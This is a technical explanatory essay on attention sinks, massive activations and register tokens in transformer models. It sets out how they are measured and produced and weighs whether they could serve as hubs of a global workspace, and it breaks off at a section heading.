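# Attention sinks, massive activations and register tokens: are they hubs of a transformer's workspace?

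## How transformers move information between positions, and what a global workspace requires

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items called tokens, such as words or image patches, and passes information between them through an operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and today's large language models descend from it. In a trained transformer, a large share of the attention usually goes to a very few tokens, often the first one, whatever the text is about. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models the first token often draws the most attention in 98% of attention heads, the units that carry out the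 operation.

Massive activations, which are internal values orders of magnitude larger than typical ones, often appear at sinks. Register tokens, which are inputs without content that designers add to give the network spare positions, can also become sinks. On a diagram of which positions attend to which, a sink resembles the hub of a communications network because nearly every line runs to it. Something like a hub is also central to global workspace theory in cognitive science, which explains conscious thought by a small shared store whose contents reach many specialised processes at once. Whether a sink does anything comparable depends on what information other positions receive from it.

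### Positions, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token occupies one position in the sequence, and the model turns it into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors had 512 numbers in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues and have tens of thousands in large models today. The model also supplies information about word order, which attention alone would ignore. Many language models place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before every input, so the first position always holds the same token.

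*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applies a standard transformer to images by splitting each image into square patches and treating the patches like words. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, split into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 196 positions. The vision transformer adds one more position, the class token, which starts as a learned vector and doesn't correspond to any patch. Its final state represents the whole image and is the only state the classifier uses.

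The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, six in the original transformer's encoder and 96 in GPT-3. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately, using the same weights for all of them. Attention is therefore the only way a position can receive information about the rest of the input.

Both parts add their output to the vector already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and writes by adding a vector back. What it writes stays until a later layer cancels it. The stream has so many dimensions that different layers can use different directions with little interference.

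Each position in a transformer has its own residual stream, which carries information from earlier layers to later ones. For example, layer 20 can use something that layer 3 wrote. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a "communication channel", and Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe it as a "shared memory". Both phrases refer to sharing between layers at a single position. A hub position would have to share information with other positions, and only attention can move information between them.

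### Attention weights and value vectors

An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and add their results to the residual stream independently. The original model had eight per layer. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors per position, the query, the key and the value. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at each position $j$. This is a single number, larger when two vectors of given length point in more similar directions. The head divides it by the square root of the key length $d_k$, which keeps the numbers from growing with the size of the vectors, and the result is the score $s_{ij}$. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the head's result is the weighted sum of the values:

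$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Vaswani and colleagues write this for all positions at once as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. Another learned matrix maps $o_i$ back to the full width of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream.

Suppose an attention head is updating position C in an input of three tokens, A, B and C, and its scores for them are 4, 1 and 0.

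| Position | Score | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 54.6 | 0.936 |
| B | 1 | 2.7 | 0.047 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 0.017 |
| Total | | 58.3 | 1.000 |

The weights sum to one for any scores, because the formula divides each exponential by their total. Lowering every score by ten, to −6, −9 and −10, shrinks each exponential by the same factor and leaves the weights unchanged. The scores therefore matter only relative to each other, and a head cannot use them to indicate that nothing in the sequence is relevant. Su and colleagues point out that even then, the query's full unit of attention must go somewhere.

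Position A receives 94% of the attention in this example, so it would appear as a sink on an attention map. What C receives also depends on the value vectors. Suppose these are (2, 1) at B and (1, −1) at C. If the value vector at A is (0, 0), the head's output is about (0.11, 0.03), which is close to zero. If it is (3, 0), the output is about (2.92, 0.03), which is almost the same as A's value vector. The attention map is identical in both cases. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that the choice of tokens to move information from is "completely separable" from the choice of information to move.

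The rest of the argument turns on three terms for what a sink can contribute:

- A no-op is a head's near-zero output, which the head obtains by attending to a position whose value vector is close to zero.
- A constant update is a non-negligible vector that a sink adds to many positions and that is the same for every input.
- A content broadcast is a non-negligible update that a sink sends to many positions, and that varies with the input and informs them about it.

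In the example, a value of (0, 0) at A gives a no-op. A value of (3, 0) in every input gives a constant update. A value that is (3, 0) for some inputs and (0, 3) for others, depending on what the input contains, gives a content broadcast.

The literature uses "broadcast" more loosely. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any sizeable update that many positions share. It treats an update that carries information about the particular input as a stronger case, in which the sink acts as a "communication hub". Its formal signatures, the size of the sink's value and the rank of the head's output, distinguish a no-op from a shared update, but they do not by themselves show whether that update is constant or carries information about the input. A paper that reports a "broadcast" may therefore have evidence only of a constant update.

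### Causal and bidirectional attention

The formula above lets any position attend to any other. The encoder of Vaswani and colleagues and the vision transformer both work this way, and such models are called bidirectional.

During training, a model that writes text one token at a time has to predict each token without seeing it. The decoder half of the original transformer therefore applies a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later positions get no weight and the remaining weights sum to one. Suppose the head from the example is now updating B, with scores of 2 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C. The mask changes their weights from about 0.26, 0.04 and 0.70 to about 0.88, 0.12 and zero. GPT-3 and many other language models have only a decoder, so every attention layer in them uses the mask.

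Under the causal mask, every later position can attend to A, but A can attend only to itself, with a weight of one in every head. The vector at A therefore cannot depend on B or C at any layer, so A cannot broadcast information about B to C. In a bidirectional model, A could gather information from the whole input in the first layer and broadcast it in the second. The same stripe on an attention map could therefore reflect this kind of broadcast in a vision transformer, which is bidirectional, but not at the first token of a causal language model.

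Another reason not to assume that a transformer has a hub is that attention can move information between positions directly, without an intermediary. Vaswani and colleagues recommended attention partly because it links any two positions in a constant number of steps, whereas a recurrent network passes information along the sequence item by item and needs more steps as the distance grows. Under a causal mask, information moves only from earlier positions to later ones, but the link is still direct. A hub might still be useful, for instance by computing a summary once for many positions to reuse, but training would have to produce it.

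### Global workspace theory

Global workspace theory starts from a brain whose parts lack that kind of direct access to one another. The psychologist Bernard Baars set it out in 1988. *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* (Baars, Geld and Kozma, 2021) describes the question behind it as how a "serial, integrated and very limited stream of consciousness" arises from a nervous system that is mostly unconscious, parallel and of enormous capacity. Baars took the term from artificial intelligence, where a global workspace was a short-lived memory through which many specialised programs could work on a problem together.

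On this account, the brain contains many specialised processors, for tasks such as recognising faces, parsing sentences or keeping one's posture, which run in parallel and unconsciously. At any moment, the system selects a small part of their output and places it in the workspace, which makes it available to all the other processors. Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache developed a neuronal version, in which the workspace consists of neurons with long-range connections, spread over much of the cortex and denser in the prefrontal areas. The workspace lets modules that do not exchange information directly "gain access to each other's content" (Dehaene and Naccache, 2001). *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) defines conscious processing as temporarily selecting one piece of information and broadcasting it to all receiving processors,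 so that any of them can read it and act on it.

A global workspace has a small capacity, which Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, put at one to four unrelated items. They suggest that the limit may arise because global broadcasts disrupt each other, so only one can take place in any 100 to 200 milliseconds. They concede that the functional reason for the limit had not yet been satisfactorily explained.

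Workspace unity is the condition that a system has one workspace rather than several separate or partly connected ones. This condition matters to the theory. Dehaene's (2026) lecture slides describe a single coalition of processors sending its outputs to the workspace at any given moment. According to Dehaene and Naccache (2001), the connection of perception, action, memory, evaluation and attention through the workspace can explain why conscious experience seems unitary. Unity is also part of what makes a workspace *global*. If a system had two workspaces, each serving half of its specialists, the specialists attached to one could not access content in the other, and the two could hold incompatible contents with nothing to force a choice between them.

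But the theory does not require the store to sit in one place. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) rejects the idea that conscious access exists solely in a given node, and describes a "distributed 'router'" of millions of neurons in many regions. Baars and colleagues similarly look for a "functional hub" rather than an anatomical one. This limits what attention sinks can show, whether or not they are hubs. If no sink is a hub, a transformer might still have a workspace spread over many positions. The evidence that Gurnee and colleagues report for a workspace inside Anthropic's model Claude concerns directions in the residual stream, not a special token.

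### Four tests for a hub position

Heavy attention to a position is not enough to make it a hub. As the three-token example shows, the positions attending to it, however many there are, may receive nothing from it or the same signal every time. Su and colleagues include low information content in their definition of a sink, which nearly rules out hubs by definition. Fesser and colleagues define a sink by the attention it receives and assume nothing about the mechanism. Their definition is better for asking whether sinks are hubs, because it leaves a sink's function to be determined by evidence.

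In workspace theory, as Mashour and colleagues describe it, workspace neurons can receive information from any processor and send it to any other, and they amplify and sustain the information they select. These properties suggest four tests for a transformer that the evidence would have to cover.

**Does the position gather content from others?** This depends on how much the position attends to other positions and on the values it gets from them, not on how much they attend to it. A researcher can test this by changing tokens elsewhere in the input and checking whether the vector at the supposed hub changes.

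**Does the position carry that content?** The information must stay in the position's residual stream up to the layers where other positions use it. One way to check is to train a simple classifier to recover facts about the input from the position's vector alone. The vector's size is poor evidence, because a massive activation that is the same for every input carries no information about the input.

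**Does it deliver the content widely?** Many positions must receive an update that is large enough to matter and that varies with the input. This rules out no-ops, which add almost nothing, and updates that are the same for every input.

**Do the recipients use the broadcast?** For Baars and colleagues, a broadcast needs an "audience" of specialists that interpret it using their own knowledge. Baars, Geld and Kozma imagine an unconscious snake detector that monitors the conscious view of a bush and distinguishes a snake from the shadow of a branch. Testing for such use in a network requires intervention. Deleting the sink's contribution is a weak test, because later layers may have come to depend on it as a constant, in which case removing it would do damage even though it carries no information about the input. A stronger test replaces the contribution with the one from a different input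 and checks whether the recipients respond more as they would to that input.

A position can pass some of these tests and fail the rest. The class token of a vision transformer trained to classify images has to gather and carry information, because it is the classifier's only input. But nothing in Dosovitskiy and colleagues' design requires it to send anything back to the patches, and a summary used only by the final classifier is not a broadcast. A position that passed all four tests would be a hub position. To count as a global workspace, it would also need a limited capacity that contents compete for, and it would have to be the only such store in the system.

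## How attention sinks are measured, where they form and what produces them

### From separator tokens to StreamingLLM

Researchers first described the pattern in BERT, an early bidirectional language model whose input format places a separator token after each piece of text. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined the model's 144 attention heads on 1,000 passages of Wikipedia. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators. Most passages had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so an even split would have given the separators about 1/64 of the attention.

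Clark and colleagues found evidence against the idea that the separator is a hub that collects information about its segment for other heads to read. Such a hub should attend broadly over the segment, but the separator gave more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other separator. They also noticed that heads with a recognisable function attended to the separator when that function did not apply. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. From layer 5 onward, the gradients indicated that small changes in attention to the separator would hardly change BERT's output. Clark and colleagues speculated that heads used the separator as a no-op. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) also reports heavy attention to the separator, from the class token in the last layer.

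Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) gave the phenomenon its present name four years later, in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while studying a failure in text generation. A language model caches the key and value vectors of earlier tokens so that it need not recompute them. In a long conversation the cache grows too large, and an obvious way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens. They found that the model breaks as soon as the first few tokens drop out. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, on a book of 65,000 tokens. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, and 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

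The content of those four tokens hardly mattered. When Xiao and colleagues replaced them with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60. They argued that the first tokens supply a large part of the total by which softmax divides, so removing them inflates every other weight. Dropping the first tokens raised perplexity from 12 to about 18 in Falcon-7B, but from about 10 to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B. Their method, StreamingLLM, never discards the first four tokens, and the models they tested with it ran stably over 4 million tokens.

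They suggested that four tokens were necessary because these models had not seen a consistent first token in training. To test this, they trained models of 160 million parameters with and without a dedicated, learnable token at the start of every sample. The model trained with this token reached a perplexity of 18.01 when the cache held only that token and recent text. The ordinary model reached 18.49 with one initial token and 18.05 with two.

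StreamingLLM showed that generation in these models depends on access to the first tokens, but not that those tokens provide useful information. A model may need a large, fixed term in its softmax denominator without using the value vector that comes with it.

### Measuring a sink

Xiao and colleagues identified sinks by looking at attention maps, which is impractical for a model with thousands of heads. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced the measure that much of the later literature uses. In a sequence of $T$ tokens, take head $h$ of layer $l$ and average the attention that position $k$ receives from itself and from every later position:

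$$\alpha_k^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{ik}^{l,h}$$

The sink metric is the share of the model's heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads each,

$$\mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{N_k^{\epsilon}}{L\,H}$$

where $N_k^{\epsilon}$ is the number of heads whose average $\alpha_k^{l,h}$ is above $\epsilon$. Gu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.3 and $T$ to 64, and acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best threshold.

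Suppose a model has three heads and reads four tokens. The table shows how much attention each position gives to the first.

| Head | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | Average | Above 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.85 | Yes |
| B | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.28 | No |
| C | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.52 | Yes |

Two of the three heads pass, so the metric is 67%. But head C spreads its attention evenly over every position it can see, without favoring the first. It passes only because early positions have so few others to attend to. Over 64 tokens, the same even spread would give an average of about 0.07, well below the threshold, so figures from sequences of different lengths are hard to compare. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) reduces the distortion by excluding attention from the first 16 query positions.

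The metric is the percentage of heads that have a sink, not the percentage of attention that the first token receives. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement of the attention itself in a 15-billion-parameter model, where the first position received 46.7% on average across layers and 83% in the most extreme layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) uses a variant of the metric that counts a head if any position in the first half of the sequence passes the threshold, so it also detects sinks after the first token.

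### How common sinks are

These measures all require access to a model's attention weights, so the published figures are for open models. Gu and colleagues found a first-token sink in most heads of every large model in their main comparison. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) and *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) extend the measurements to newer models, using stricter thresholds.

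| Model | Threshold | Heads with a first-token sink |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.3 | 77.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.3 | 92.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.3 | 97.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.3 | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4 | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.8 | 78.3% |

Most of the gap between 99% and 46% probably comes from the difference in threshold, because the two Llama models with 8 billion parameters are closely related. Within the Llama 3.1 family, where the threshold is constant, sinks are more common in the larger models. They also appear in models as small as Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. The subject of the text makes almost no difference, and neither does the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Even strings of random tokens produce a sink in 91% of LLaMA3-8B's heads.

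Sinks are weaker in the earliest layers, and the depth at which they form depends on the model. Yang and Song recorded the first layer in which at least half of the heads had a first-position sink. This was usually layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 3 or 7 in Qwen3-8B, and the first layer they measured in Llama 3.1-8B. In GLM-Z1-32B the layer varied from prompt to prompt, and in Qwen3.6-27B sinks appeared, disappeared and came back. Even Qwen2.5-7B, which normally has sinks, never met the criterion on 71 of 500 longer texts.

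OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, released in August 2025, have a built-in substitute for a sink. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, each head has a learned number that counts toward the softmax total but belongs to no token, so the weights on actual tokens can sum to less than one. Yang and Song still found a first-position sink in GPT-OSS-20B, though its visibility depended on the type of attention a layer used. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that in diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right, sinks often fall on mask tokens or white space away from the start.

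### What training conditions produce sinks

A newly initialised model has no sink. To find out what creates one, Gu and colleagues trained many small Llama-style models, each with about 60 million parameters, on 5 billion tokens and changed one condition at a time. Under their default settings, the sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and then grew. By the end of training, 18% of heads had a first-token sink.

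Gu and colleagues found that successful optimisation affected whether a sink formed. Lower learning rates delayed and weakened the sink, while batch size had no effect. When they trained on a small enough dataset for the same number of steps, the sink disappeared, and a further check indicated that overfitting was not the cause. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, had a stronger influence. Without it, 15% of heads had a sink. A moderately high setting raised this to 41%, and an extreme one removed the sink but also ruined the model's predictions.

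Chance also affects how strong a sink becomes, at least in very small models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports three training runs that differed only in their random seed. The first position ended up with 46%, 9% and 41% of the attention. A single small run is therefore weak evidence that a design change has prevented a sink.

The most informative change Gu and colleagues made was to replace the softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between zero and one independently of the others, and not to normalise the weights to sum to one. Only 0.4% of heads then had a sink, and the model predicted text slightly better than before. When they kept the sigmoid but restored the normalisation, 30% of heads had a sink. In models of 1 billion parameters, removing the normalisation reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45%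 to 2.5%, with a slightly worse loss of 3.10 against 3.07. So the requirement that weights sum to one, more than the exponential function, produces sinks in these models.

Gu and colleagues say that attention sinks stem "at least partially" from normalisation, and a later result supports their caution. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applies a version of their metric to Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state and has no softmax attention. The first token dominates in this model too, increasingly so in deeper layers. However, researchers reconstruct the model's "attention" from its equations, so the resemblance may not reflect a common cause.

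Another experiment by Gu and colleagues tested whether a sink needs to add anything to a head's output. They gave each head an extra key, a learned vector belonging to no token, and fixed the corresponding value at zero. The sink left the first token entirely and appeared on the extra key in 73% of heads, and the model's loss did not suffer. When they fixed the value at a large arbitrary vector instead, the sink returned to the first token. Evidently, a sink can work without adding anything to the output. But the sink formed on the extra key just as readily when its value was also learned, so the experiment does not rule out that some heads would use a constant update if they could learn one.

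### Why the sink is usually at the first position

Xiao and colleagues proposed that the first token becomes the sink because, under a causal mask, it is the only one that every position can attend to. Experiments that change the training data support this in part. Gu and colleagues placed the same fixed token at the second or third position of every training sequence, and the sink moved to that token. Apparently, a model can use a token that never changes as a sink even more easily than the first token.

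They did not try later positions, but Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) did in *Attention Needs to Focus*. A fixed token near the start took over as the sink. When they inserted it at about position 16 or later, the first token kept that role. A plausible reason is that positions before the fixed token cannot attend to it. With the fixed token at position 2, this affects only position 1, which can attend only to itself anyway. With the fixed token at position 16, it affects 15 positions, most of which need another sink. Once the model has learned to use the first token for them, it can use it for every position.

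Visibility cannot be the whole explanation, though. Gu and colleagues also trained models in which each position could attend only to a window of recent tokens. When the window no longer included the first token, the earliest token in the window did not become a sink in its place. Something must therefore distinguish the actual first token from the earliest visible one.

Attention sinks do not seem to depend on how the model encodes word order. Most recent open models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that their dot product reflects the distance between them. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) rotated the first token's key in five trained models as if the token stood at a random later position, and the sink hardly changed. Gu and colleagues had already found that sinks form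 under every common position encoding, and also with none.

The first position is also unusual because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. When Kiya and colleagues imposed the same restriction on position 16 in every layer, a second sink appeared there. The table gives the share of heads with a sink, for inputs without a BOS token.

| Model | Position 1, unchanged | Position 1, key rotated | Position 16, unchanged | Position 16, attending only to itself |
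|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.1% | 92.7% | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.2% | 91.3% | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.7% | 79.3% | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 73.4% | 75.5% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.4% | 15.3% | 3.7% | 15.1% |

Their explanation is that ordinary positions receive a mixture of many value vectors, while a position that attends only to itself receives its own value vector unmixed, and later layers can detect the difference. This would also explain why Gu and colleagues found that the sink in LLaMA3-8B disappears when the input is a single token repeated 64 times. Any weighted average of identical value vectors is that same vector, so every position looks like the first.

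The evidence for unmixed values is good for the Llama models and Qwen2, but weaker for other models. Mistral-7B-v0.3 barely has a first-position sink without its BOS token, and it responded weakly to the intervention. Kiya and colleagues changed the rotation of the first key but not of the queries, so rotary encoding could still contribute in some way.

### The circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 marks the first position more directly, by adding a learned position vector to each token's embedding, and its sink moves with the first position's vector. When Gu and colleagues swapped the vectors for positions 1 and 5 in GPT2-XL, using inputs of repeated tokens, the share of heads with a sink at position 1 fell from 62% to 1%, and the share with one at position 5 rose to 58%.

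Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the steps in between, in the version with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 adds a constant vector, or bias, to every query and every key. Before scaling, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is therefore

$$(x_i W_q + b_q)\cdot(x_j W_k + b_k)$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the (normalised) vectors at the two positions, $W_q$ and $W_k$ are the query and key matrices, and $b_q$ and $b_k$ are the biases. Multiplying this out gives four terms. One of them, $b_q \cdot x_j W_k$, does not depend on $i$ at all. If it is large for some position $j$, every query gives that position a high score, whatever the query contains.

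In GPT-2 this term is unusually large for the first position. The feed-forward network in the first layer turns the first position vector into one with extreme values in three channels. The key matrices in later layers then map those channels onto a direction close to that of the query bias. Training has adjusted the feed-forward network, the key matrices and the query bias to one another.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the account by disabling one part at a time and measuring the average attention from the second half of a 40-token input to the first position.

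| Change | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the query bias to zero | 25.1% |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 1.7% |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 28.3% |
| Remove the three extreme channels from the key matrices | 36.7% |
| Remove three random channels from the key matrices | 56.3% |
| Set the first token's own vector to zero | 56.1% |

The last two rows are controls. Erasing the first token's identity has no effect, so the circuit responds to the token's position, not its identity. The query bias and the three channels clearly matter, but much of the sink remains without either, and Ran-Milo and colleagues accept that other components contribute.

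Ran-Milo and colleagues infer from other models that no part of the GPT-2 circuit is necessary for sinks in general, and that different architectures must form them in different ways. Many architectures with sinks have no query bias, some have no feed-forward networks, and some have no position encoding. The inference is sound for these specific parts, but it leaves open how much the mechanisms differ. The researchers note that a model without a query bias might build an equivalent from some feature that is the same at every position.

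The circuit also involves only queries and keys, which determine where attention goes. It does not explain what the value vector at the first position adds to the positions that attend to it, and Ran-Milo and colleagues make no claim about what the sink is for. If models form sinks through different mechanisms, a finding about what sinks do in one architecture may not apply to another either.

### Must a sink be uninformative?

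Researchers disagree about whether a position that carries useful information can count as a sink. Su and colleagues include low information content in their definition. They write that high attention alone "does not suffice" and that the essential property is a mismatch between the high attention a token receives and its small contribution. Xiao and colleagues likewise introduced sinks as tokens that attract attention without being semantically important.

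The extra condition excludes positions that many heads attend to because they are relevant, such as a name that every later sentence refers to, which few people would call a sink. But the condition would also settle the hub question in advance. If an experiment showed that a heavily attended position gathered and broadcast content, that position would no longer count as a sink, so no evidence could refute the claim that sinks are never hubs.

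"Low information" is also ambiguous, since it can describe either the input token or the vector at its position in a later layer. A separator token or a patch of blank sky has little content of its own, but in a bidirectional model its position could collect content from the rest of the input. Clark and colleagues checked what BERT's separator attended to rather than assuming it was empty because it resembles punctuation.

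Some recent work disputes that sinks contribute little. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis of models that process both images and text, according to which the sink encodes "structured, global information" that influences what the model writes. *Contribution Weights* (2026) argues that the value vectors of sinks tend to point away from those of meaningful tokens, and so suppress weak signals rather than adding nothing. Either claim may be wrong, but the definition of a sink should not assume that it contributes little.

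According to the MIT HAN Lab account, the term "attention sink" comes from graph theory, where a sink is a node with incoming connections and no outgoing ones. The term fits a diagram in which arrows run from each position to the positions it attends to. But information travels the opposite way, from the attended position to the one attending. If the arrows followed the information, the first token of a causal model would have many outgoing connections and no incoming ones from other positions, which would make it a source in graph theory.

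A neutral definition refers only to attention. *Surgery* (2026) defines the sink token as the one that receives the most attention from the others, wherever it is in the input. Taken literally, this is too broad, because every input has a most-attended token, even when attention is spread almost evenly. A threshold solves that problem, provided it suits the length of the input. Su and colleagues also give an attention-only formula, which requires a sink to receive more than a set multiple of the average, for example 1,000 times. Each token's attention weights sum to one, so the average attention received is also one, and no token can exceed 1,000 times that average in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

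The most useful definition here is therefore one like Fesser and colleagues', in which a sink is any position that draws a disproportionate share of attention from many others, whatever its function. This will sometimes include a token that is simply relevant, like the name in the example above. That is acceptable because tests of what a position gathers and sends can distinguish such cases afterwards.

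## How massive activations arise and how they relate to sinks

Extreme values like those in three of GPT-2's channels appear in models of many sizes and families. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, which gave the values their name. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, the residual stream in a middle layer holds about 40,000 numbers for a short sentence, with a median magnitude of about 0.2. At most four of them are far larger. In one case these were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, so the largest was more than 10,000 times the median.

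The four values occupy channels 1415 and 2533 at two positions, the first token and the first full stop or line break. Sun and colleagues count a value as a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. The channels are fixed for each model, but the positions vary between models. LLaMA2-13B has massive activations only at the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also has them at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of".

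Massive activations barely change with the input. Over 100 long texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear, the model's perplexity went from 5.47 to infinity, but it stayed at 5.47 when they set them to their averages instead. Because constant values work as well as the original ones, Sun and colleagues interpret massive activations as bias terms.

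Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 18 models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Replacing the massive activations with their averages made almost no difference in any model, but the effect of setting them to zero varied widely between models. The table shows perplexity on WikiText.

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
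| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

OLMo-7B had massive activations and depended on them, but the later OLMo-2-7B had none. Owen and colleagues noticed that massive activations tend to matter more in models where they appear abruptly, but they found exceptions and no reliable way to predict which models depend on them.

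### How one early block produces them

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* tracks massive activations through the network. It counts attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B make 64 blocks. The massive activations appear in block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer. They persist because each block only adds to the residual stream, and the blocks that follow typically add values two to three orders of magnitude smaller to the same channels. Block 62 then cancels them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. Qwen3 8B follows the same pattern, with the rise in block 14 and the cancellation in blocks 70 and 72 of 72.

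The early feed-forward block can produce such large numbers because it multiplies its input by itself. In Llama and many other recent models, this block computes

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot W_{\text{up}}\tilde h\right)$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the vector at one position after normalisation, which rescales it to length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of channels. $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each multiply this vector, $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, and $W_{\text{down}}$ maps the products back to the residual stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero.

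If SiLU changes little, every output channel is a sum of products of pairs of input channels. In most channels the contributions stay modest. In the few channels that carry massive activations, a single direction in the input dominates the sum, and the output of channel $k$ is approximately

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta$$

where $s$ is that direction, $\theta$ is the angle between it and the input, and $\lambda_k$ is the strength of the amplification. Suppose $d$ is 4,096, as in Llama 2 7B, and $\lambda_k$ is 1. An input whose cosine with $s$ is 0.05 gives an output of about 10, and one whose cosine is 0.7 gives about 2,000. The cosine is 14 times larger and the output 196 times larger. All the affected channels share nearly the same direction $s$, so they become large together, in ratios that depend only on their $\lambda_k$.

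This derivation assumes that SiLU acts almost like the identity. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, checked the assumption in six models and found that it roughly holds in only one, LLaMA-2-7B. They propose that the trigger is a single input channel, which differs between models. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it is channel 894. In one sequence of five random tokens, this channel was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 at the others. Every other channel of the first token stayed below 2 in magnitude.

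To test the idea, Mao and colleagues fed the block random vectors with the largest entry moved into a chosen channel. Massive activations appeared when that was channel 894, but not when it was channel 0 or 1742. Their analysis still gives quadratic growth, but it doesn't assume that SiLU leaves its input unchanged. If one input channel is very large, SiLU either passes an intermediate value almost unchanged or reduces it to nearly zero. The values that pass are multiplied by a second projection of the same channel, so the output grows with the square of that channel's value. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, nearly all of the output comes from one column of $W_{\text{down}}$, which has most of its weight in a few channels. A single channel is a special case of a direction, so this corrects the account of the amplifier but doesn't overturn it.

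The normalisation just before the feed-forward block also contributes to massive activations. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the normalisation's learned scales enlarge the first token's representation far more than other tokens', and the feed-forward block then amplifies it much further.

### Why almost any first token triggers the amplifier

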